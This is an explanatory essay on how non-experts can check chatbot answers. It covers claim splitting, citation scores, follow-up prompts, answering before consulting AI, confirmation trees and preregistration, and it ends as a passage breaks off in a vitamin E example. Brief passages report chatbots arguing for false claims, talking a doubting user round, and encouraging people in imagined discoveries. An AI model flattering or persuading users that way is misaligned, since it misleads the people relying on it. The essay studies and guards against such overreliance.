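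Having the documents on the page probably contributed to the better ratio here, 2.1 against 1.08 for Kim and colleagues' links, but it may not explain all of the difference. The claims were different, only four of the verdicts were wrong, and "do more research" is an easier choice than contradicting the model. The documents were also short, selected in advance and described to participants as reasonably reliable, whereas a user who opens a forty-page report has to find the relevant passage first.

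### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, and a source that supports most of them can make the whole answer look sound. Automated fact-checkers often deal with this by splitting the answer up:

1. Divide the answer into statements that each contain one fact, and replace words like "he" or "it" with names so that each statement makes sense alone.
2. Search for passages relevant to each statement.
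3. Compare the statement with the passages, and label it as supported, contradicted or not settled by them.
4. Report the labels together with the passages.

One false claim in Si and colleagues' experiment shows why this is useful. According to the claim, Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees baseball team, led them to four World Series championships, and ranks third of all time with 2,326 wins as a manager.

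| Statement | What the evidence shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Torre managed the Yankees | He did | Supported |
| The Yankees won four World Series under Torre | They won four | Supported |
| Torre had 2,326 wins as a manager | He had 2,326 | Supported |
| Torre ranks third of all time in wins | He ranks fifth | Contradicted |

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to argue that the whole claim was true, it repeated the false ranking alongside the correct facts, and some participants believed it. Checking the ranking alone would have required one number from one passage.

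*DeepTRACE* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to score an answer's citations. It makes one grid showing which sources the answer cites for each statement, and another showing which sources really support each statement. Two scores follow from the overlap:

citation accuracy = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement ÷ all the supporting links there could have been

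In one worked example, an answer has seven citations, and four of them support their statements, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten cases of a source supporting a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Both scores are useful because an answer with only one citation, if it was correct, could score 100% for accuracy and still leave most of its statements unsupported.

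Search is often the weakest part of automated checking. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 59.5% of the time without retrieved passages and 78.0% with them. With passages, its accuracy was 80.4% when they contained all the necessary evidence and 67.6% when they didn't. People had trouble with missing evidence too. One participant, checking the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, found only a couple of tours in the passages and judged the claim true. A checker needs a label for questions that the evidence doesn't settle, or it has to guess as this participant did.

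The measured accuracy of the comparison itself varies between studies. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model, answered eight questions about the contents of journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. The Colombian legal team agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts on bad citations 91% of the time. But the fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues gave to their participants was right only 60.5% of the time on the sentences where its confidence was lowest, and the graders in *OpenBioRQ* disagreed by five points about how many citations led to the wrong paper. Automatic checking looks useful for finding statements that deserve a closer look, but a passed check is weaker evidence for a statement than the source passage itself.

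A user can do a rough version of this by asking a chatbot to list the claims in an answer and copy out the sentence from the source that supports each one. Searching the source for those sentences catches invented quotations without requiring any judgment. The user then compares each claim with its quoted sentence, which takes no more expertise than understanding the claim.

### Sending the model back to the evidence

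Mike Caulfield, known for the SIFT method of checking web pages, recommends asking a chatbot follow-up questions about the evidence. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?* (Willison, 2025) describes Caulfield's example, a photograph supposedly showing Shirley Slade, an American pilot in the Second World War. The AI mode in Google's search engine usually identified the photograph as a fake but occasionally accepted it as real. Caulfield's follow-up asked for the evidence for and against the photograph being of her. The reply first found evidence on both sides, then concluded that the photograph was fake.

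Caulfield uses the term "sorting prompts" for follow-up questions such as one that asks for the facts, misconceptions and hype about a claim. Another asks for the most recent information, how it changes the analysis, and a link to it. Unlike "are you sure?", these questions prompt the model to search again without hinting at the answer the user wants.

Willison's post gives an example but doesn't test the method, so the best evidence comes from experiments with similar methods. In a small preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then repeat them using follow-up prompts. The suggested prompts included asking for sources and why the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeated tasks, people gave the same answer. The other three answers changed from wrong to right, and in two of those cases ChatGPT had corrected itself. People's confidence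 rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, mostly without any change in the answer.

Checking sources seems to have mattered more than the prompts. Across both rounds, participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first but found the mistake by checking the sources.

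Asking for evidence on both sides also resembles the paired explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment. Compared with a single explanation, they raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the model's verdict was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on *q*, the chance that the model is right. The two methods produce equally many correct decisions when

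0.73*q* + 0.56(1 − *q*) = 0.87*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 0.6. Below 60%, reading both sides is better on average, and above it the single explanation is. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions. Reading both sides would prevent 21 errors on the questions it got wrong and cause 126 on the questions it got right. That only makes sense if accepting a wrong answer is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is quite possible when the question is about a drug dose.

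These numbers probably make Caulfield's approach look worse than it is. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate arguments for each side from a fixed set of passages, while a current chatbot can search again and indicate that one side's evidence is much stronger. A fair test would let people use a chatbot that runs real searches, and measure how often the follow-up turned right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones.

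### When the sources are wrong or one-sided

Caulfield points out that the model's wrong answers about the photograph were correct summaries of web pages that contained misinformation, not hallucinations. This kind of error is especially difficult for a non-expert to catch, because the user opens the link, finds the claim there and feels reassured. When an error is copied from a source, checking that source has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the page would support the claim equally well whether or not it was true.

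Warren and colleagues included an example in their model's instructions that shows how such errors survive. The claim is that Winston Churchill once remarked that a pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity. One passage attributes the remark to Churchill, and another to the Reverend F. W. Cole, president of the Cardiff Free Church Council. The intended verdict is that the claim is false. A chatbot that found only the first passage could give the exact words and a working link to a page that supports the claim, and the attribution would still be wrong. Ten more pages crediting Churchill would add little if they had copied from one another.

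People sometimes judge a source's quality by unhelpful signs. When Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, participants tried to infer reliability from format, language and especially the presence of statistics. They found documents with numbers more credible even though they couldn't see where the numbers came from. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, including links in a wrong answer that had no explanation raised participants' average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though they didn't open most of the links.

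It helps to trace a claim to its original source, such as an interview, court ruling or survey, and read the sentences around it. This would reveal what the windmill meme left out. It also helps to look for a source that had a reason to disagree, for much the same reason that an opponent improves a debate. A review that covers all the studies on a subject is a better guide to whether one study is typical than any number of links chosen by a chatbot. Deciding before reading the answer which sources will count makes it harder to favour the ones that happen to agree.

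Sometimes good sources conflict and a non-expert has no way to choose between them. The claim is then unresolved, and the user can take the conflicting passages to someone who knows the field. That person can answer a question about two specific passages much faster than they can check everything a chatbot wrote.

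## Writing down your own answer before seeing the model's

Someone who checks an answer against its sources has usually read the answer first, and may already lean towards it. People's judgments tend to stay close to the first answer or figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A user can avoid this by writing down their own answer before asking the model. If the two answers match, the user has reason to be a little more confident. If they differ, a user who doesn't know the field has to decide which one to believe, and people are not very good at that.

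### A second person instead of advice

AI usually serves as an adviser, making a suggestion that a person accepts or rejects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each answer the question without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers without having seen any AI advice, and that answer is final.

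Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, not with live participants. The datasets contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, some with AI advice and some without. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of unaided people and worked out what the tree would have decided.

| Task | Type of AI | AI accuracy | Tree's advantage over advised people (points) | Second person needed |
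|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | classifier based on word counts | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | statistical formula | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | image classifier | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | video classifier | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | image classifier | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Political headlines | ChatGPT 3.5 | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
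| Colonoscopy videos, expert doctors | medical video system | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | RoBERTa text classifier | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy videos, less experienced doctors | medical video system | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | RoBERTa text classifier | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The tree did better than advised people on all ten datasets, though on four of them the difference could be due to chance. The pooled advantage was 4.45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The rearrest data pulled that figure up, because they supplied 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. The plain average of the ten advantages is about 3.4 points. In return, the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. (One passage in the paper gives the lower figure as 22%, but its own table has 20%.)

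Only the headline task used a chatbot, an old one called ChatGPT 3.5. It scored just 52%, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. RoBERTa, also a language model, only labelled reviews as positive or negative. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to an AI's verdict than of how they respond to a chatbot's written argument.

### How people respond when the AI contradicts them

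The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, advised people switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree chose that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but the second person gave the right answer only 47% of the time. (In four datasets, different people had answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people switched.)

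Advised people were therefore better at resisting wrong advice, but the AI was right and the person wrong more often (21% of all cases) than the reverse (13%).

Berger and colleagues conclude that people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and also follow advice too rarely. The second problem seems to explain most of the tree's advantage. In the figures above, advised people were right in about 52% of disagreements, and the second person was right in about 62%. But the AI was also right in about 62% (21 out of 34), so always siding with the AI would have worked as well as asking a second person. These are rounded averages across very different tasks, but they suggest that the tree may be no better than the AI alone.

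### When the tree beats the AI alone

The answer depends on how accurate the people and the AI are. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. Assume that there are two possible answers, that both people are equally accurate, and that everyone's errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
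- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right, with probability *h*(1 − *a*)*h*.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right, with probability (1 − *h*)*ah*.

Adding these together gives

accuracy of the tree = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The tree beats the AI when this is greater than *a*. Moving the terms with *a* to one side gives *h*² > *a*(1 − 2*h* + 2*h*²). The expression in brackets equals *h*² + (1 − *h*)², so the condition is

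*a* < *h*² ÷ (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

The right-hand side is the chance that two people are right when they independently give the same answer. The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it improves on the AI only if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI.

| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy at which the tree stops helping | Tree's accuracy with a 90% AI | Second person needed with a 90% AI |
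|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 75% | 46% |
| 65% | 78% | 83% | 38% |
| 75% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 85% | 97% | 95% | 22% |

A non-expert using a strong model is likely to be near the top of this table. If two people who are each right 55% of the time could outvote an AI that is right 90% of the time, the group would be right 75% of the time. The two people would overrule the AI on about 21% of questions and be right in only about one in seven of those cases.

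The hotel reviews come close to this situation. People judging whether a review was fake were right about 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the formula puts the tree's accuracy at about 70%. That was still higher than the accuracy of people who had the AI's plain advice, because they ignored so much of it.

Berger and colleagues also examined 16 versions of these experiments in which people received explanations or other information about the AI. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three, all involving hotel reviews. Its largest loss, 6 points, was against people who saw the AI's verdict along with its accuracy. When people do little better than chance, telling them how accurate the AI is may be more useful than finding a second person.

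In practice, people's errors are not independent either. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, tested the procedure on six datasets, one of which used a language model's forecasts. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it did worse than the AI alone on all six datasets, even though the researchers set each AI's threshold for answering "yes" to suit the tree. In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other more than they resembled the AI's, which makes two people's agreement less reliable than the formula assumes.

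A non-expert can still benefit from the tree if the second person knows the field. When a user who is right 55% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 90% of the time, the model is right in about 88% of cases, so asking a second person helps only if that person is right more often than that on the disputed questions. A specialist who is right 95% of the time would raise overall accuracy to about 93%, but would have to answer nearly half of the questions. Few people could arrange that for everyday use, though some might for a contract or a diagnosis.

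### Doctors who answered before seeing a language model

Language models can be more persuasive than the classifiers in most of those datasets. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from Llama 4, which had searched medical texts and cited its sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and they could change their own.

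The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Doctors switched 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, nearly twice the 34% in the ten datasets. They kept their right answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong.

Doctors who had written down the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one source seemed to support it. They also adopted the model's right answers more often when a source seemed to support them (76.9% versus 34.0%). Because the doctors judged this support, some may have rated sources as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, if citations can lead specialists to abandon right answers in their own field, writing down an answer first probably gives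 a non-expert little protection.

Every doctor in that experiment answered first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) varied the order in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. One group could use the model from the start of each diagnostic case, while the other wrote down their answers before consulting it.

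Doctors who used the model from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's analysis and 82% after. The 3-point difference in final scores could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. The trial provides no evidence that answering first improves decisions.

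But the doctors who answered first may have received worse advice. They had to paste their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 29 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time, compared with 3% for a model that had not seen them. Everett and colleagues measured this only after noticing it in the transcripts, but the large difference is a good reason for users to keep their own answer out of the chat until the model has replied.

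Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

### Interfaces that make people think first

Some software hides the AI's suggestion until the user has answered. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve the same purpose.

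Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method before chatbots were in wide use. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some workers saw the model's suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, others had to answer before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well the workers identified the ingredient.

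| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | not applicable |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance but didn't make them more accurate overall. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that they did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled out the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out that the forcing designs made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than those in the forcing designs. The three designs gave similar results, so the benefit can't be attributed specifically to answering first.

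People in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, but not significantly more difficult or less appealing. These average ratings only partly support the paper's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

When the researchers scored the whole task, people who enjoy mental effort also seemed to benefit more from forcing than people who enjoy it less. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, so this difference may depend on the measure.

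Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had more success with 214 people who used a language model for writing tasks. Before reviewing the model's draft, some participants had to answer short questions about its plan.

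Asking what the plan assumed reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. A user could ask what an answer assumes about their situation, such as which country they live in or what other medicines they take.

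### Your answer as a vote or a warning

A user can treat their written answer as a vote to weigh against the model's, or as a warning that something needs checking. As a vote, it's usually too weak to matter. If there are two possible answers and the user is right with probability *h*, agreement multiplies the odds that the model is right by *h* ÷ (1 − *h*). That is about 1.2 for a user who is right 55% of the time and 3 for one who is right 75% of the time.

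| Accuracy of the user | Chance a 90% model is right if they agree | Chance it is right if they disagree | Share of the model's errors that cause a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 92% | 88% | 55% |
| 75% | 96% | 75% | 75% |

Even the better-informed user should normally side with the model after a disagreement if they can't check further. Disagreements are more useful if they can. By checking only the 30% of answers that differ from their own, this user would look into three quarters of the model's errors. The less informed user would check 46% of answers and look into 55% of the errors, which is hardly better than checking answers at random. For either user, if the model was right, checking its answer takes a few minutes, whereas overriding it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

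The check has to come from outside the conversation that caused the surprise. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes participants who noticed that they disagreed with a language model and then discussed the disagreement with that same model. One reported, "it convinced me". These participants relied heavily on the model and didn't look at outside sources, even though they seemed to sense that something might be wrong.

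A warning is also more useful if the user knows how sure they were and why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the model's answer until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it, and a confidence from 0 to 100. The same record would help a non-expert tell whether a disagreement with the model is about something they know, such as when a symptom began, or something they guessed.

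The proposal leaves open whether writing down an answer first reduces harmful reliance or makes people cling to a wrong answer. Clinging to a wrong answer could be a serious problem for a non-expert. Suppose someone who is right 55% of the time uses a model that is right 90% of the time, and responds to disagreement as people did on average in the ten datasets. They would be right about 68% of the time, 22 points lower than if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

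People can avoid most of that loss by keeping their own answer when they know it and otherwise deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have done this in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, those who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about difficult questions, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that the advantage came from cross-examining the model.

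Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and others' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI is usually better than a non-expert, except on details of the person's own life that it has no access to.

For questions with a numerical answer, a written record also shows how far the model moved the user. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure of this called the weight of advice:

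weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (model's answer − first answer)

Someone who expects a car repair to cost £400, gets an estimate of £1,000 from a chatbot and settles on £700 has given the chatbot's advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

Neither number shows whether the advice was worth following. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who were told the right answer each time learned within a few rounds how much to rely on a model. Everyday use rarely provides such feedback, but someone who has written down both estimates can compare them with the mechanic's bill.

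## Fixing the checks before seeing the answer

People who have written down their own answer can still choose their checks after reading the model's answer, and they will be tempted to choose checks that the model's answer passes. They might search for the model's exact words, skip an inconvenient source, or ask again until they get a reply they like. Scientists face the same temptation when they analyse data. Their main safeguard is preregistration, which means recording the question, the measurements and the planned analysis before they see any results.

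### What preregistration prevents

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That standard works for a single test, but someone who runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effect has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. Trying many analyses and reporting only the significant one is called p-hacking.

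*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recounts the case of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, which had reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. Investigators found that the lab's researchers had often re-analysed their data in different ways until they got a significant result, a practice known as p-hacking. The lab's head, Brian Wansink, resigned, and journals retracted 18 of its papers. Few cases are so blatant, but weak findings are common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* repeated the tests of 274 published claims and got a significant result in the same direction for only 55%, though p-hacking is just one possible reason.

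Heart research gives a good idea of what changes when researchers have to state their plans in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been publicly registered beforehand, and 17 (57%) reported a benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only 2 (8%) reported a benefit.

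Twelve of those 25 trials did find a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half could have claimed success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. However, the comparison is between two periods, and a shortage of promising new heart drugs may explain part of the drop.

### When it works and when it doesn't

*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarises earlier comparisons of preregistered studies with other studies and adds one from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The percentages are shares of studies or hypotheses with positive results.

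| Comparison | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first comparison | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, second comparison | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, third comparison | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, public registries only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Parapsychology, plans sent to a journal | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Parapsychology, plans reviewed by a registry | 16% | 46.6% |

Wiseman and Watt suspect that scrutiny explains the odd one out. Psychology's large public registries rarely examine a plan closely, and researchers can hide one they regret. The parapsychology registry reviews every plan for a confirmatory study, asks for changes to nearly all of them, and never lets anyone withdraw one after testing starts. That explanation fits the table but remains a guess, because nobody assigned studies to the groups at random. (If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of the hypotheses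 should have come out positive by chance, so even 16% suggests some remaining flaws or missing results.)

There is similar evidence from economics. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan had significantly less of it. The published version, by Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), adds that many registrations are too vague to constrain what researchers do once they have the data.

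Registration hasn't always reduced positive results in medicine either. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones did. According to Wiseman and Watt, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the one in the register for about a third of registered clinical trials.

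A 2023 paper credited preregistration and related practices with making psychology findings highly repeatable, but the researchers had falsely stated that they preregistered the analyses behind their headline claim. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes how *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation that took more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among its reasons.

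### Asking until the answer pleases

A chat with a model makes this kind of selection easy. Another attempt takes almost no effort, each rewording seems reasonable at the time, and only the user knows how many attempts there were.

Suppose someone hopes that an expense is tax-deductible. The model gives the right answer in 90% of new conversations, and the user keeps asking until it says yes or they run out of patience. If the attempts are independent, the chance of eventually getting a yes when the true answer is no is

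1 − 0.9ⁿ

where *n* is the largest number of attempts the user will make. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of the eventual yes.

| Most attempts | Gets a yes if it is deductible | Gets a yes if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 1.5 |

If a user keeps asking a question until the model gives the answer they want, the tenth reply looks as convincing as the first would have, but is much weaker evidence. The model often repeats the same answer, which slows this process down. Rewording the question speeds it up, especially when the new wording reveals which answer the user wants.

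Asking several times is fine if the user decides on the number in advance and counts every reply. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, asks whether researchers could get the benefits of preregistration if their reports instead disclosed everything they did. For chatbot users, that would mean keeping every conversation and reviewing them all. This would expose the nine discarded replies, but the user would still have to decide how to interpret nine noes and one yes, and it's easier to decide that fairly before seeing the replies.

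### Committing before the model exists

Researchers who use language models to analyse data have the same problem on a larger scale, because they can run a model on all their data, look at the result and then adjust the prompt. Thomas and colleagues showed how much this can change the result. They gave models 100 reviews of scientific papers and asked which ones an AI had written. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct answer was presumably none.

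Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified none of the peer reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 13% when it read them in batches of ten. GPT-5.1 classified 2% as AI-written with a plain prompt and 8% with a hint that polished or generic writing suggests AI. With the same hint, GPT-5.2, released a month later, classified none as AI-written. Someone who wanted to claim that AI was writing peer reviews could have found a combination of model, prompt and batch size that supported the claim.

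Ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this, because the researcher can try everything on an existing model and then "register" the version that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Settle the prompts and settings using current models.
2. Publish the full plan, including the data, the exact prompts, how to treat unusable replies, and how to interpret the result.
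3. Define which future models qualify, precisely enough that a stranger could apply the definition to any new release.
4. Run the plan on the first qualifying model released afterwards, and report the result.

They tested this on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. Besides the reviews, they used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about 50% of the pairs. They counted a "hack" whenever a model classified at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

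On the next model, 17 of the 23 hacks for the reviews (74%) failed, as did 32 of the 44 for the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on its predecessor failed on it.

The paper doesn't give a baseline for these rates, but its published results imply one. On the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations were hacks, or 24%. A combination that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than average. Most of the diary hacks therefore look like luck. A model guessing at random has about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times out of 100. On the reviews, combinations that had worked on one model worked on the next 26% of the time, compared with an average of 12%.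 Some prompts there therefore had an effect that carried over between models, especially those that presented reviews in batches.

This doesn't undermine the method, because p-hacking mostly means selecting lucky results, and a fresh test is the right way to expose them. But the figure of roughly 73% partly reflects how rarely these hacks occurred in the first place. A researcher who picked the combination most likely to survive would have been caught at least 60% of the time. The method also detected real differences in calories about as well as a repeat run on the same model did.

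Waiting for a newer model wouldn't have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one combination, and a researcher who hadn't committed to a plan could have searched for one.

The average wait for a new model was about two weeks, which is acceptable for a research paper but too long for most everyday questions. A non-expert can use part of the idea by settling the wording with one model, then asking the final question only once, using another company's model that they haven't asked yet. This protects only people who are trying not to fool themselves, since nothing stops them from going on to a third model. Nobody has tested whether it works for factual questions.

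### Checks that can't change the decision

Committing to a check is worthwhile only if the check can tell good answers from bad ones. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered test of whether stricter checks lead to better discoveries in automated research. The test used a very small language model to propose rules for scheduling jobs in a factory and for deciding how much computing work cars should hand over to roadside units.

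Each task had 100 sessions. In each session the model proposed 20 rules, and a program generated another 20 at random for comparison. The researchers then applied weak, standard and strict sets of checks to the same proposals. For each set, they took the best-scoring rule that passed and tried it once on new data.

The checks did differ in strictness. When the researchers ran them on 429 artificial rules, the strict set rejected the most on both tasks. On factory scheduling, the weak set rejected none, the standard set 1.7% and the strict set 10.9%. (On the other task, the three sets were within about a percentage point of each other.)

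But in the factory, stricter checking didn't reliably increase the model's advantage over random rules, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. On the car task, the advantage shrank from 0.102 to 0.062. In one session, the strict checks rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on new data, and its replacement scored zero.

The registered criterion was flawed. It required the advantage to increase from weak to standard checks and again from standard to strict, but the weak and standard checks selected the same rule in 100 of 100 factory sessions and 99 of 100 car sessions. The first increase was therefore practically impossible, and the study would have failed the criterion however well the strict checks performed. Chen and colleagues recommend testing whether a criterion can be met before committing to it. The separate comparison between strict and weak checks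 could have gone either way, so the study still provides some evidence, though from one small model and a paper that has not yet passed peer review.

A non-expert is more likely to make the opposite mistake and choose a check that can't fail. Most wrong answers will pass checks such as "the answer cites a real law" or "the explanation makes sense". The user can test a check by changing the dose, date or article number in an answer and seeing whether the altered answer fails, much as Chen and colleagues tried theirs on artificial rules. If the altered answer still passes, the user needs another check. A failure is encouraging but not conclusive, because models' real mistakes may be harder to catch.

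Checks also can't produce a right answer that nobody has proposed. In the factory, adding the random rules to the model's proposals improved the results more than stricter checking did. Chen and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, however, and didn't find it on the car task. If a model's answer fails, the user has to look elsewhere for another answer rather than relax the checks until the failed one passes.

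### Advice for people with a breakthrough

Some people come out of long conversations with a chatbot believing they have made a scientific discovery. They usually haven't, and the chatbot that encouraged them is the wrong one to ask. Advice for people in this position relies heavily on deciding on the checks in advance.

Non-experts who have developed an idea with a chatbot should describe it to a model that had no part in it, with its memory turned off, and present the idea as someone else's work. They should decide how much weight to give the verdict before reading it. If the verdict is critical, they shouldn't take it back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. If the idea survives, they should write down a prediction that could turn out wrong, register it along with the planned analysis, and then run the experiment.

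Deciding beforehand how much weight to give the second model's verdict makes the verdict harder to dismiss, but that model may also flatter the user or misunderstand the idea. The prediction is a better safeguard because its outcome doesn't depend on any model's opinion. However, not all good science starts with a prediction, so failing to produce one doesn't prove that an idea is worthless.

### A written plan for one question

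The same approach works for an ordinary factual question. The plan can fit on half a page, and the user should finish it, along with their own answer, before asking any model:

1. Write the question narrowly enough that it has one answer.
2. For each possible answer, write down what would count against it.
3. List which kinds of source will count and which won't.
4. Name the models to ask, the exact wording, and the number of attempts. Every attempt counts, including the ones that go badly.
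5. Write the rule for accepting the answer, rejecting it or asking an expert. Every possible combination of findings should lead to one of the three.

The models should see only the question, since the rest of the plan might reveal what the user expects. If the plan has to change later, the user should note the change and the reason instead of overwriting the original.

Suppose a woman wonders whether to take vitamin E for her heart.

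| Part of the plan | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Do vitamin E supplements lower a woman's risk of heart attacks and similar events? |
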